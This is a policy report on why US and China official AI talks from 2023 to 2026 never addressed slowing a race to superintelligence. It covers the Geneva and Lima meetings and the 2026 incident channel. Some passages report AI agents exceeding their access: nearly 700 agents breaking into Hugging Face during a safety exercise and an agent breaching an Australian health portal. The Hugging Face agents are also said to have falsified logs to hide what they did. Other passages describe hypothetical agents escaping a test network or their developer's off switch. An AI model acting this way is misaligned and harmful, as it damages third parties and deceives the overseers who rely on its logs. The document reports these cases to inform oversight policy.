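# Why the United States and China have no dialogue on avoiding a race to superintelligence

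## What would count as a dialogue on avoiding a race to superintelligence?

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), have held official talks about it since 2024. Fudan University traces these talks to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would open a dialogue. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a new series of talks, which the US government calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and on a line of communication for AI incidents.

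Neither government has disclosed any discussion in these talks of whether the two countries should slow down, accept limits, or otherwise avoid a race to superintelligence, although someone who knew only the name of the 2026 talks would probably assume they had discussed it.

### The terms

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including chemistry, law, military command and programming. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a lower bar. It means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, so an office could use the same system for bookkeeping and translation. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* places AGI one stage below superintelligence. There is no agreed test for AGI, so two governments could sign a pledge about it and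 then argue for years over whether it had arrived.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that makes its successors more capable, so that progress feeds on itself. A model finds a better way to train models, its developer uses the method to build the next one, and the new model finds a further improvement sooner than the old one did. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of that process if nothing constrains it, as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports. *Loss of control* is the situation Wang has in mind, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An AI agent that had copied itself onto outside computers, where its developer's off switch did not reach, would be an example. (American and Chinese officials do not always mean the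 same thing by the phrase.)

In a *race to superintelligence*, each side speeds up and accepts more risk because it fears the other will get there first. For example, a company might want three more months to test a new model but skip them because a foreign rival is one month behind. Ordinary commercial rivalry also makes firms hurry, but in this kind of race the fear of coming second makes a developer drop a precaution it would otherwise have taken. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in 2026, accusing the industry of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

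The usual proposed remedy is *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing work on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, so that safety research can keep up. For instance, both governments might forbid their companies to train a larger model until outside testers had finished with the last one. A pause, in which frontier training stops altogether, is the extreme case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for pacing and argued that it would need cooperation between the United States and China. ChinaTechNews.com notes that he also wants to keep China from becoming the dominant AI power. These aims conflict, because a government has little reason to join a slowdown that keeps it in second place.

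### A test with three conditions

Diplomats distinguish *official talks*, between government representatives, from *Track II talks*, in which experts meet unofficially. Some of these experts are former officials or current government advisers, but none can commit a state to anything. One Track II example is the China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security. Its thirteenth round, held in Dubai in November 2025, had more than 30 members, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. The experts worked on a scheme for grading AI risks and compared what each side means by "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (CISS, 2025), an account by the Tsinghua University centre whose director took part. Another unofficial group met in October 2025 to discuss the digital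 economy. In a consensus document published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026), its members agreed that AI poses systemic risks no single country can address alone.

A dialogue on the race, as opposed to a dialogue on AI, has to meet three conditions:

1. It is official.
2. It recurs.
3. Its agenda includes the speed or the limits of frontier development.

The first condition is needed because only governments can hold their own companies back, or credibly offer to. The thirteen rounds of talks in Dubai and elsewhere are a durable conversation, but they don't meet this condition. The second is needed because one meeting lets each side do little more than read out a position, and because any limit on AI would need revision as models improved. The third excludes other AI topics that two governments might discuss.

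The bar is low because neither side has to agree to anything. A meeting at which both delegations flatly refused to slow down would count, as long as the question was on the agenda and they planned to meet again.

Much worthwhile diplomacy would not count as a dialogue on avoiding a race to superintelligence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from a Californian institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, lists Xi's public agreement with Biden in November 2024 that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons. That agreement rules out one use of AI but does not limit how fast laboratories build it. A channel for incidents helps after something has gone wrong. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to stop non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US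 Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance* reports. Such a protocol concerns who has the models, not how quickly anyone builds better ones.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US-China AI dialogue: what should it discuss next?"), that the two governments turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Whether such talks would count as a dialogue on avoiding a race to superintelligence depends on what the rules covered. A duty to test a model before selling it slows sales, but it need not slow development if the company can go on using the untested model in-house to build the next one, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

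### Why the name misleads

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump restated his opposition to regulating AI and said he hoped other countries would adopt a new name for it, "Super Intelligence", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法*. A week later, the White House executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) required federal agencies to use the name "to the maximum extent permitted by law".

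Trump's order defines "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, so the term includes junk-mail filters and programs that recommend films. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition that would better reflect what current frontier systems can do. Giella, writing on 6 December, still gives the old definition.

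Spelling helps somewhat to tell the two apart. Giella points out that the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the administration's term is two capitalized words. But usage in Washington is inconsistent. The State Department's web page for Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains, opens with "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it, which would give the abbreviation two meanings in Washington.

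The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is, by its title, a dialogue on AI in general, and the Chinese text shows this more plainly than the American one. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, Washington time, at the end of Xi's state visit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. The Chinese State Council published its own list of eight results on 26 September. Xinhua, the state news agency, carried it in English as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and Yicai's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) has the Chinese original.

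| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
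| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

Apart from the name, the two passages nearly match, which suggests that the delegations worked from a common draft. Both use the phrase "risks and benefits", which is broad enough to cover almost anything, including a slowdown, but commits neither side to raising one. The difference between "by" and "in" looks minor, and two days later China's commerce ministry used a third wording, "before the end of November", in a statement summarised in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. In the same statement, the ministry counts a session during the trade talks of 20–23 September, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, as the first meeting. That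 fits the word "next" in both texts, although some reports took the November meeting to be the first.

The two accounts differ in the last row of the table. Trump wrote after the summit that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, but Gulf News' *China responds to Trump's 'super intelligence' push after Xi meeting* notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied it. On 26 September a foreign ministry spokesperson answered a written question about the name in three sentences, which Qiushi's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) reproduces in full. The spokesperson said that the two presidents had discussed artificial intelligence in depth, that China attaches importance to the American position on the wording and respects the American usage, and that the technology is still developing and all parties can talk further and seek consensus in light of events. The spokesperson used the ordinary Chinese term for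 artificial intelligence throughout. To *seek* consensus implies that there isn't one yet, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim of an agreed name. By 28 September another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was calling the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports.

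### Official contacts, November 2023 to December 2026

Every contact in the table below was or will be official, so the marks cover only the other two conditions. "No" in the last column means that neither government has publicly listed the speed or limits of frontier AI development as a subject of the contact. Governments publish very little about such meetings, so the subject may have come up in private.

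That doubt is most serious for September 2026. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave Super Intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same view, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress and that the leaders had not spent much time on the matter, as Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports. His two remarks about China's position conflict. If the later one is accurate, someone on the Chinese side did bring up the speed of development, but a passing exchange between leaders is not an agenda item, and the Chinese text does not mention it.

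The Chinese foreign ministry is the source for the earlier contact in May 2026, as reported in People's Daily's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced it at that point, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The November session is less certain. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as set for that month. A Chinese state-media account in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists the likely topics as risk grading, incident reporting and a wider governance framework.

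| Date | Official contact | Recurs? | Speed or limits on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree in San Francisco to start an AI dialogue | Planned | No |
| May 2024 | The two governments hold a first round in Geneva | No second round | No |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons | No | No; a limit on use only |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI | Planned | No |
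| 20–23 September 2026 | He and Bessent's teams hold the first session of the new dialogue | Yes | No |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi endorse the dialogue and an incident channel in Washington | Yes | No; Trump's accounts conflict |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss AI | Leaders' meetings continue | No |
| November 2026 | Next session of the dialogue due; unconfirmed | Yes, if it met | Not among the reported topics |
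| December 2026 | Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in the United States | Leaders' meetings continue | None announced |

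## What happened when the two governments first talked about AI in 2024?

When Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks at their meeting in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, their governments described the talks somewhat differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) said the talks would address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the agreement to set up talks but did not mention risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted at the time that the Chinese statement was vaguer, since it listed AI among subjects, such as counter-narcotics, on which the two countries should cooperate.

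An American official could therefore read the mandate as covering dangerous frontier systems, while a Chinese official could read it as covering anything related to AI, including US limits on selling chips to China. Neither reading explicitly included the speed of development. The American reading was closer to that subject, because any long discussion of the risks of advanced systems leads to the question of how soon they will arrive.

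In April 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing to go ahead with a first round of talks on AI, as BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024) reports. Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) described that round as the start of a series.

### What Washington ruled out beforehand

Four days before the meeting, American officials told reporters that each side would explain how it defined "risk" and "safety" and what it was doing about them at home, according to Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024). They said nobody planned a joint statement, and one official ruled out any cooperation on frontier research. He also said that US technology protection policies, chiefly the export controls on advanced chips, were "not up for negotiation", though Han adds that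 Washington was willing to start a channel for discussing such issues. In Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), an official said the emphasis would be on advanced systems and compared the talks to Cold War contacts with the Soviet Union over nuclear war.

According to a note by the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, cited by Han, the United States mainly wanted to discuss how to manage the development of frontier models, especially high-risk ones. China would have preferred to discuss developing AI together. If that is right, and if the Chinese delegation also hoped for relief from export controls, as people who attended later said, then American officials had publicly rejected both ideas before the talks began.

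Both governments could benefit from meeting even if they settled nothing. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Han that Beijing expected to gain insight and influence from such discussions and wanted to look like a responsible power. An American official similarly told Han that the United States would be more persuasive in other countries if they saw it engaging seriously with China on safety.

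### Seven hours in Geneva

The delegations met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, with about nine officials on each side. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy staff) and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation from several ministries and a Communist Party office.

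The next day each government published its own summary. The American one is on the White House website. Yang's department put the Chinese one on its social media account, and Geopolitechs has a full English translation.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks, global governance, and AI's role in economic and social development |
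| International rules | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework, with the United Nations in the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | US "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The two complaints are the most specific points in either summary, and neither is a response to the other. Keaten and Chan (2024) point out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the White House spokesperson did not explain what misuse she meant, but officials had said beforehand that they would object to the Chinese military's growing use of AI. Keaten and Chan also note that giving the UN the leading role could sideline the United States. Neither government reported any exchange about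 slowing or limiting frontier development.

Accounts differ even on the broad subject of the Geneva talks. The Japan Times reported that officials from both sides stressed their wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. Six months later, Renshaw and Hunnicutt of Reuters wrote in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that the talks were not believed to have covered decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both reports can be true if delegates mentioned the danger in general terms but never discussed who would order a launch. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) state in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting focused on military applications, which is harder to reconcile with the other reports and matches neither government's summary.

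### What people who were there remembered

In May 2026, the week Trump flew to Beijing, the Los Angeles Times published the recollections of four people who had attended. The paper does not name them, but they describe the day from the American side. The US delegation arrived with high hopes, they said, and quickly lost them. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and soon turned to export controls, which they saw as one more attempt to hold China back. (The high hopes are a little surprising, given how firmly American officials had told reporters to expect no results. Either the public modesty was for show or two years of hindsight had sharpened the disappointment.)

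Scott Singer, who works on Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, gives a similar account. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he writes that the Americans want to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese want the chip controls lifted. Washington refused in 2024 to trade chips for safety commitments, he adds, so the talks could not resolve the Chinese complaint.

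Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser and Chhabra's superior, offered the Los Angeles Times an explanation. He said Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap. Chinese officials, he said, were also less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming and would transform everything. They were thinking about AI spreading through the Chinese economy, and loss of control seemed to them abstract and not very relevant to that.

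Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed. He told the paper that Chinese technologists follow American work closely, and that the heads of leading Chinese labs have complained publicly that they lack the computing power to keep up at the frontier. He thinks China trails because it is unable to get ahead, not because it chose a different approach.

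Sullivan and Remler agree about how the Chinese delegation behaved but disagree about why, which matters for any later talks about the race. If Sullivan is right, better evidence that advanced systems are dangerous might change Chinese minds. If Remler is right, Chinese officials already understood much of the danger and had a reason to play it down, because a country that is behind and short of chips stands to lose from talks that might lock in the gap. Better evidence would then do less, unless it also changed what China expected to lose. The record of one seven-hour meeting doesn't show which explanation is right, because a sincere sceptic and a tactical one would both have called the risk theoretical and asked about chips.

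The suspicion of a trap also had some basis in that month's news. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cited a Reuters report that the Biden administration was making preliminary plans to keep the most advanced American models from China. From Beijing, the Americans seemed to be proposing to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while preparing to further limit China's access to it. This helps explain why a Chinese diplomat might have heard the American worry about runaway AI as a prelude to new restrictions, though nothing in the attendees' account suggests that the worry was insincere.

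### What Chinese accounts add

These recollections are nearly all American. The Chinese accounts of Geneva come from officials speaking for the government, state media and scholars, and none is a participant's memory of what people said in the room. The scholars in Global Times presented China as open and the United States as the obstacle. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, said Chinese representatives had pointed out inappropriate American actions because China wanted AI to benefit everyone. Lü Xiang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, took American officials' remarks before the meeting as a sign that hardliners in Washington would not change. In China Daily, *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) portrayed the meeting as a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other. Fudan University, looking back two years later, describes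 in-depth discussions of AI risks and global governance and does not mention a quarrel.

The Chinese foreign ministry reported its own protest over export controls, which confirms that part of the American account. Chinese sources differ from the Americans only over what the protest meant. The American attendees remember it as a change of subject, but Li says the restrictions belonged in the discussion because they hindered cooperation.

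The other claim, that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI, comes from the four attendees and Sullivan. The foreign ministry reported that both sides gave their views of AI's risks and recognised that it brings risks as well as opportunities. So the Chinese delegation did not deny that AI could be dangerous, but the ministry did not name the risks, which may not have included runaway AI. Chinese delegates may well have said something more careful than the Americans remember, or diplomats without instructions on the subject may have kept to general remarks that the Americans took for indifference. The attendees' version is probably right in outline, since four people gave it and it agrees with what Singer and Sullivan report. But it is evidence of what one delegation said on one day in 2024, and weaker evidence of what the Chinese leadership believed then. It is little evidence of what the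 leadership believes now.

### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI and for work on the risks of AI systems.

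China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the sentence on nuclear weapons in almost identical words, but leaves out military AI and the risks of AI systems. The ministry's longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published a few hours later, includes both. So Beijing had accepted the language about risk but, as after Woodside, left it out of its main announcement.

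The nuclear promise had been hard to secure. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match American declarations on the subject since before Geneva. Zhao had told Han in May that Chinese policy experts favoured keeping humans in the loop, but that the leadership found the subject "politically unappealing". When Sullivan briefed the press in Lima, a reporter reminded him that China had declined earlier that autumn to join a document with similar language from a summit in Seoul. Sullivan would not guess why Beijing had changed its position. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he answered that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside.

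The Lima agreement succeeded mainly because neither government had to change what it was doing. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side already thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and that the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. This is easy to confirm for the United States. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that Washington had made the same commitment by itself in 2022. Liang's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024) reports that Biden's officials restated the policy a few weeks before Lima. The evidence for China is thinner and consists largely of Zhao's remark about the experts. If he was right, the obstacle had been the Chinese leadership's reluctance to discuss nuclear weapons with Washington at all, and the two presidents avoided it by agreeing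 on a single sentence without opening arms control talks.

The promise also avoided everything that had gone wrong in Geneva. It did not cover chips or require the two sides to agree on how likely runaway AI was or what "safety" meant. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving a machine control of nuclear weapons. He described a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on basically anything in either field. He said they had to start somewhere to reduce that danger, with a basic principle.

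A promise to slow the race would be different, because delaying the next training run by six months would require a company to leave expensive chips idle and its government to trust that a foreign rival was doing the same. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Lima agreement proved the two countries could do something about AI. That seems fair for promises that require neither side to change course, but the agreement offers very little evidence about whether they could agree to slow down.

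People with experience of such negotiations seem to draw a similar line. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former US diplomat Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China to rate twelve possible topics for AI talks. They rated only two above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix security holes in open-source software. Six people from unofficial AI safety talks rated nearly every topic as more feasible. Both groups are tiny, and because Kimmel asked them in 2026, the high rating for nuclear risk may partly reflect what had already happened in Lima.

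### Why there was no second round

During two days of talks in August 2024, Sullivan and Wang agreed to another meeting about AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) listed a second round "at an appropriate time" and reported that Wang called on the United States to stop suppressing China in science and technology. The following month, *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, by the Chinese scholar Peng (2024), still referred to the second round as a future event.

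The second round never took place. Sullivan blames the change of president. In Lima a reporter asked him whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out what the two sides had agreed, and he replied, "No, obviously not." He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to take up the AI dialogue, but that they took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. Sullivan is not a neutral witness about his successors, but Fudan University, on the Chinese side, also says the second round did not go ahead as planned after Trump's return. RSIS had warned in May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks, that a Trump administration might suspend the dialogue.

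This explains the lack of a second round in 2025 better than it does in 2024. Biden's officials had eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration, but the timing never got more specific than "an appropriate time". Fudan University calls the second round "originally scheduled", though the foreign ministry gave no date. Most likely, the Geneva talks had given neither side much reason to hurry. The Americans had no new answer on export controls, and the Chinese had shown little interest in the American agenda. The coming US election might also leave any follow-up to a different administration, and the presidents could take up the nuclear promise directly.

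Kimmel lists several ways in which dialogues between the two countries have ended. The most dramatic is a political crisis, as when China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. A new administration could end the AI dialogue without a crisis, simply by not arranging another meeting, because none was scheduled and the delegations had no unfinished text to return to.

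When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, AI was still one of the areas that the two sides considered promising for cooperation, according to Fudan University. But *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety, up to May 2026. A new American model, Claude Mythos, brought the freeze to an end. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding unknown flaws in software. According to the Los Angeles Times, the model alarmed officials in both capitals, and they were quietly discussing an emergency channel for AI before Trump's trip to Beijing in May.

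## What have the talks of 2026 covered, and what have they left out?

Claude Mythos was awkward for both governments, because a program that finds unknown flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whether that is a bank repairing its systems or a thief breaking into them. Much of the same software is used around the world, so a flaw in a common operating system exposes hospitals in both Shanghai and Chicago. Anthropic had kept the model from the public, but neither government could count on the next developer of such a model to do the same.

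In early May 2026, a week before Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, Lingling Wei of the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering recurring official talks on AI. People familiar with the plans told her the talks could cover AI models behaving unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state groups using powerful open-source tools. Bessent was leading the American side. Beijing had not yet named his counterpart, though a vice finance minister, Liao Min, was already involved.

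It is hard to say how much of this was due to Mythos. The Los Angeles Times connects the model with the quiet discussions before the summit, and the timing fits. Wei does not mention Mythos and traces the leaders' interest to 2023, when Xi invited Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, to Beijing and Kissinger wanted AI on the agenda. An unofficial group grew out of that visit, led on the American side by Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and including people from major Chinese AI companies. So the idea of talks predated Mythos. The model probably explains why officials took up the idea that spring, and perhaps why they focused mainly on accidents and cyberattacks, which two rivals can both want to prevent while still competing.

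### Beijing in May, New York in September

The Beijing summit of 14–15 May ended with an agreement to hold talks, but only the Chinese side included it in its announcement. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, a commentary on the agreement, is mostly about business: Lenovo's joint project with Nvidia, Chinese open-source models, and an American television host buying sausages from a robot kiosk in Beijing. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the return of American poultry to the Chinese market, but nothing on AI. This omission doesn't show that Trump agreed to nothing, since the White House wrote the document to advertise gains for workers and farmers, and a plan to hold talks would have added little to those.

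The first session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during trade talks. He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the US side, with the trade representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's report, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI only in its last line. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, said the session was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Any follow-up would go through the same mechanism.

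This arrangement has a clear advantage over Geneva, where the delegations parted without a date for another meeting. Trade officials have to keep meeting because tariffs and truces expire, and the AI talks can take place at the same meetings. The disadvantage is that the same people will now also have to deal with disputes over tariffs and chips at those meetings.

Most of what is known about the agenda comes from Bessent. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated that weekend on creating a line of communication for incidents. 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) ("China and the US to resume AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen") adds that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that nobody can control. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*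 reports that he also named the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible subject for later sessions. Both governments could reduce all of these dangers without slowing their laboratories.

### Washington

Both governments' texts from the summit of 23–25 September contain two AI commitments, the dialogue on "risks and benefits" and the incident channel. Apart from the disputed name of the technology, neither text contains anything more on AI. The White House fact sheet is far more specific about coal. China plans to import at least 10 million metric tons of it from the United States in 2027 and again in 2028, The Korea Times reports. It would be easy to tell if China missed that target, whereas almost any meeting would fulfil the commitment to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits.

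At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries were able, and had a duty, to keep AI's development "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Because he referred to AI's development and not just its use, his statement could in principle support a discussion of limits. For example, a government might argue that a laboratory should not let AI improve itself faster than people can check the results. But the Chinese list of results contains no such proposal, and a Chinese official could equally use Xi's words to mean that companies should test their products properly and obey the law.

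### How the incident channel would work

Bessent's basic idea is that either government should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its country's models, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. Suppose that an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets out of the test network and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Wuhan. Chinese officials see an attack coming from the United States. A call from Washington might persuade them that it was an accident and help them to stop it. For that to happen:

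1. The company has to notice what its agent has done and tell the American government.
2. American officials have to decide that the incident is serious enough for a warning.
3. Someone has to contact a Chinese official who understands the message and can act on it.
4. The Chinese side has to answer, believe the warning and do something useful with it.

The governments have not published rules for any of these steps.

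VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several American specialists how the gaps might be filled. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and only then could they agree on when to notify each other. Washington has fewer ways than Beijing to pressure its companies. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, which makes a new national reporting requirement seem less likely.

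Even a strict duty would not help if the company did not know about an incident. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A developer that relies on those logs may learn of such an incident late, or from the victim. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, and a line between the United States and China would not have warned Australia.

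The specialists also had different thresholds in mind, neither of which was an agreed rule. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce frequent alerts, and each would reveal something about what American or Chinese models can do. Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan's threshold would reveal less, but incidents would often meet it only after the harm had been done.

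Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel seems much better suited to accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would be very unlikely to announce it. A warning might still make sense if criminals were behind the attack.

For staff, Triolo suggested technical specialists who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson thought that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. These suggestions are compatible, but someone has to decide in advance who will alert the president to such an incident.

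Rush Doshi, who led the Biden administration's negotiations over the first AI dialogue, doubts the fourth step. He questions whether China would use a hotline at all. He told Wei that Chinese officials did not answer existing crisis lines in 2001, when an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, or in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Those examples are sobering but not quite comparable, because the Americans wanted explanations that Beijing had reasons to withhold. If a runaway agent were disabling computers in Chinese hospitals, a Chinese official would have a better reason to answer, to find out what the Americans knew. Doshi's worry applies more strongly when the runaway agent is Chinese.

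### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the next summit, Bessent set out his plans in prepared remarks to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, which Reuters reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, but warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests overlap.

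The item on testing is the most substantial in the sequence because it concerns the models themselves and not just what happens after an accident. It is still modest, since exchanging best practices obliges nobody to adopt them and, as with Abiri's proposal, testing before release need not slow development. The speech also set out what one government expected to discuss, not an agreement. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working.

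Some observers doubted that the talks could achieve much more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the September results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow, because China was near enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up. Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown University researcher, told VOA that the realistic goal was just to start discussing how each country saw the risks.

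### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In his opening remarks, Trump spoke about energy, Iran, trade and American farmers. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions days earlier.

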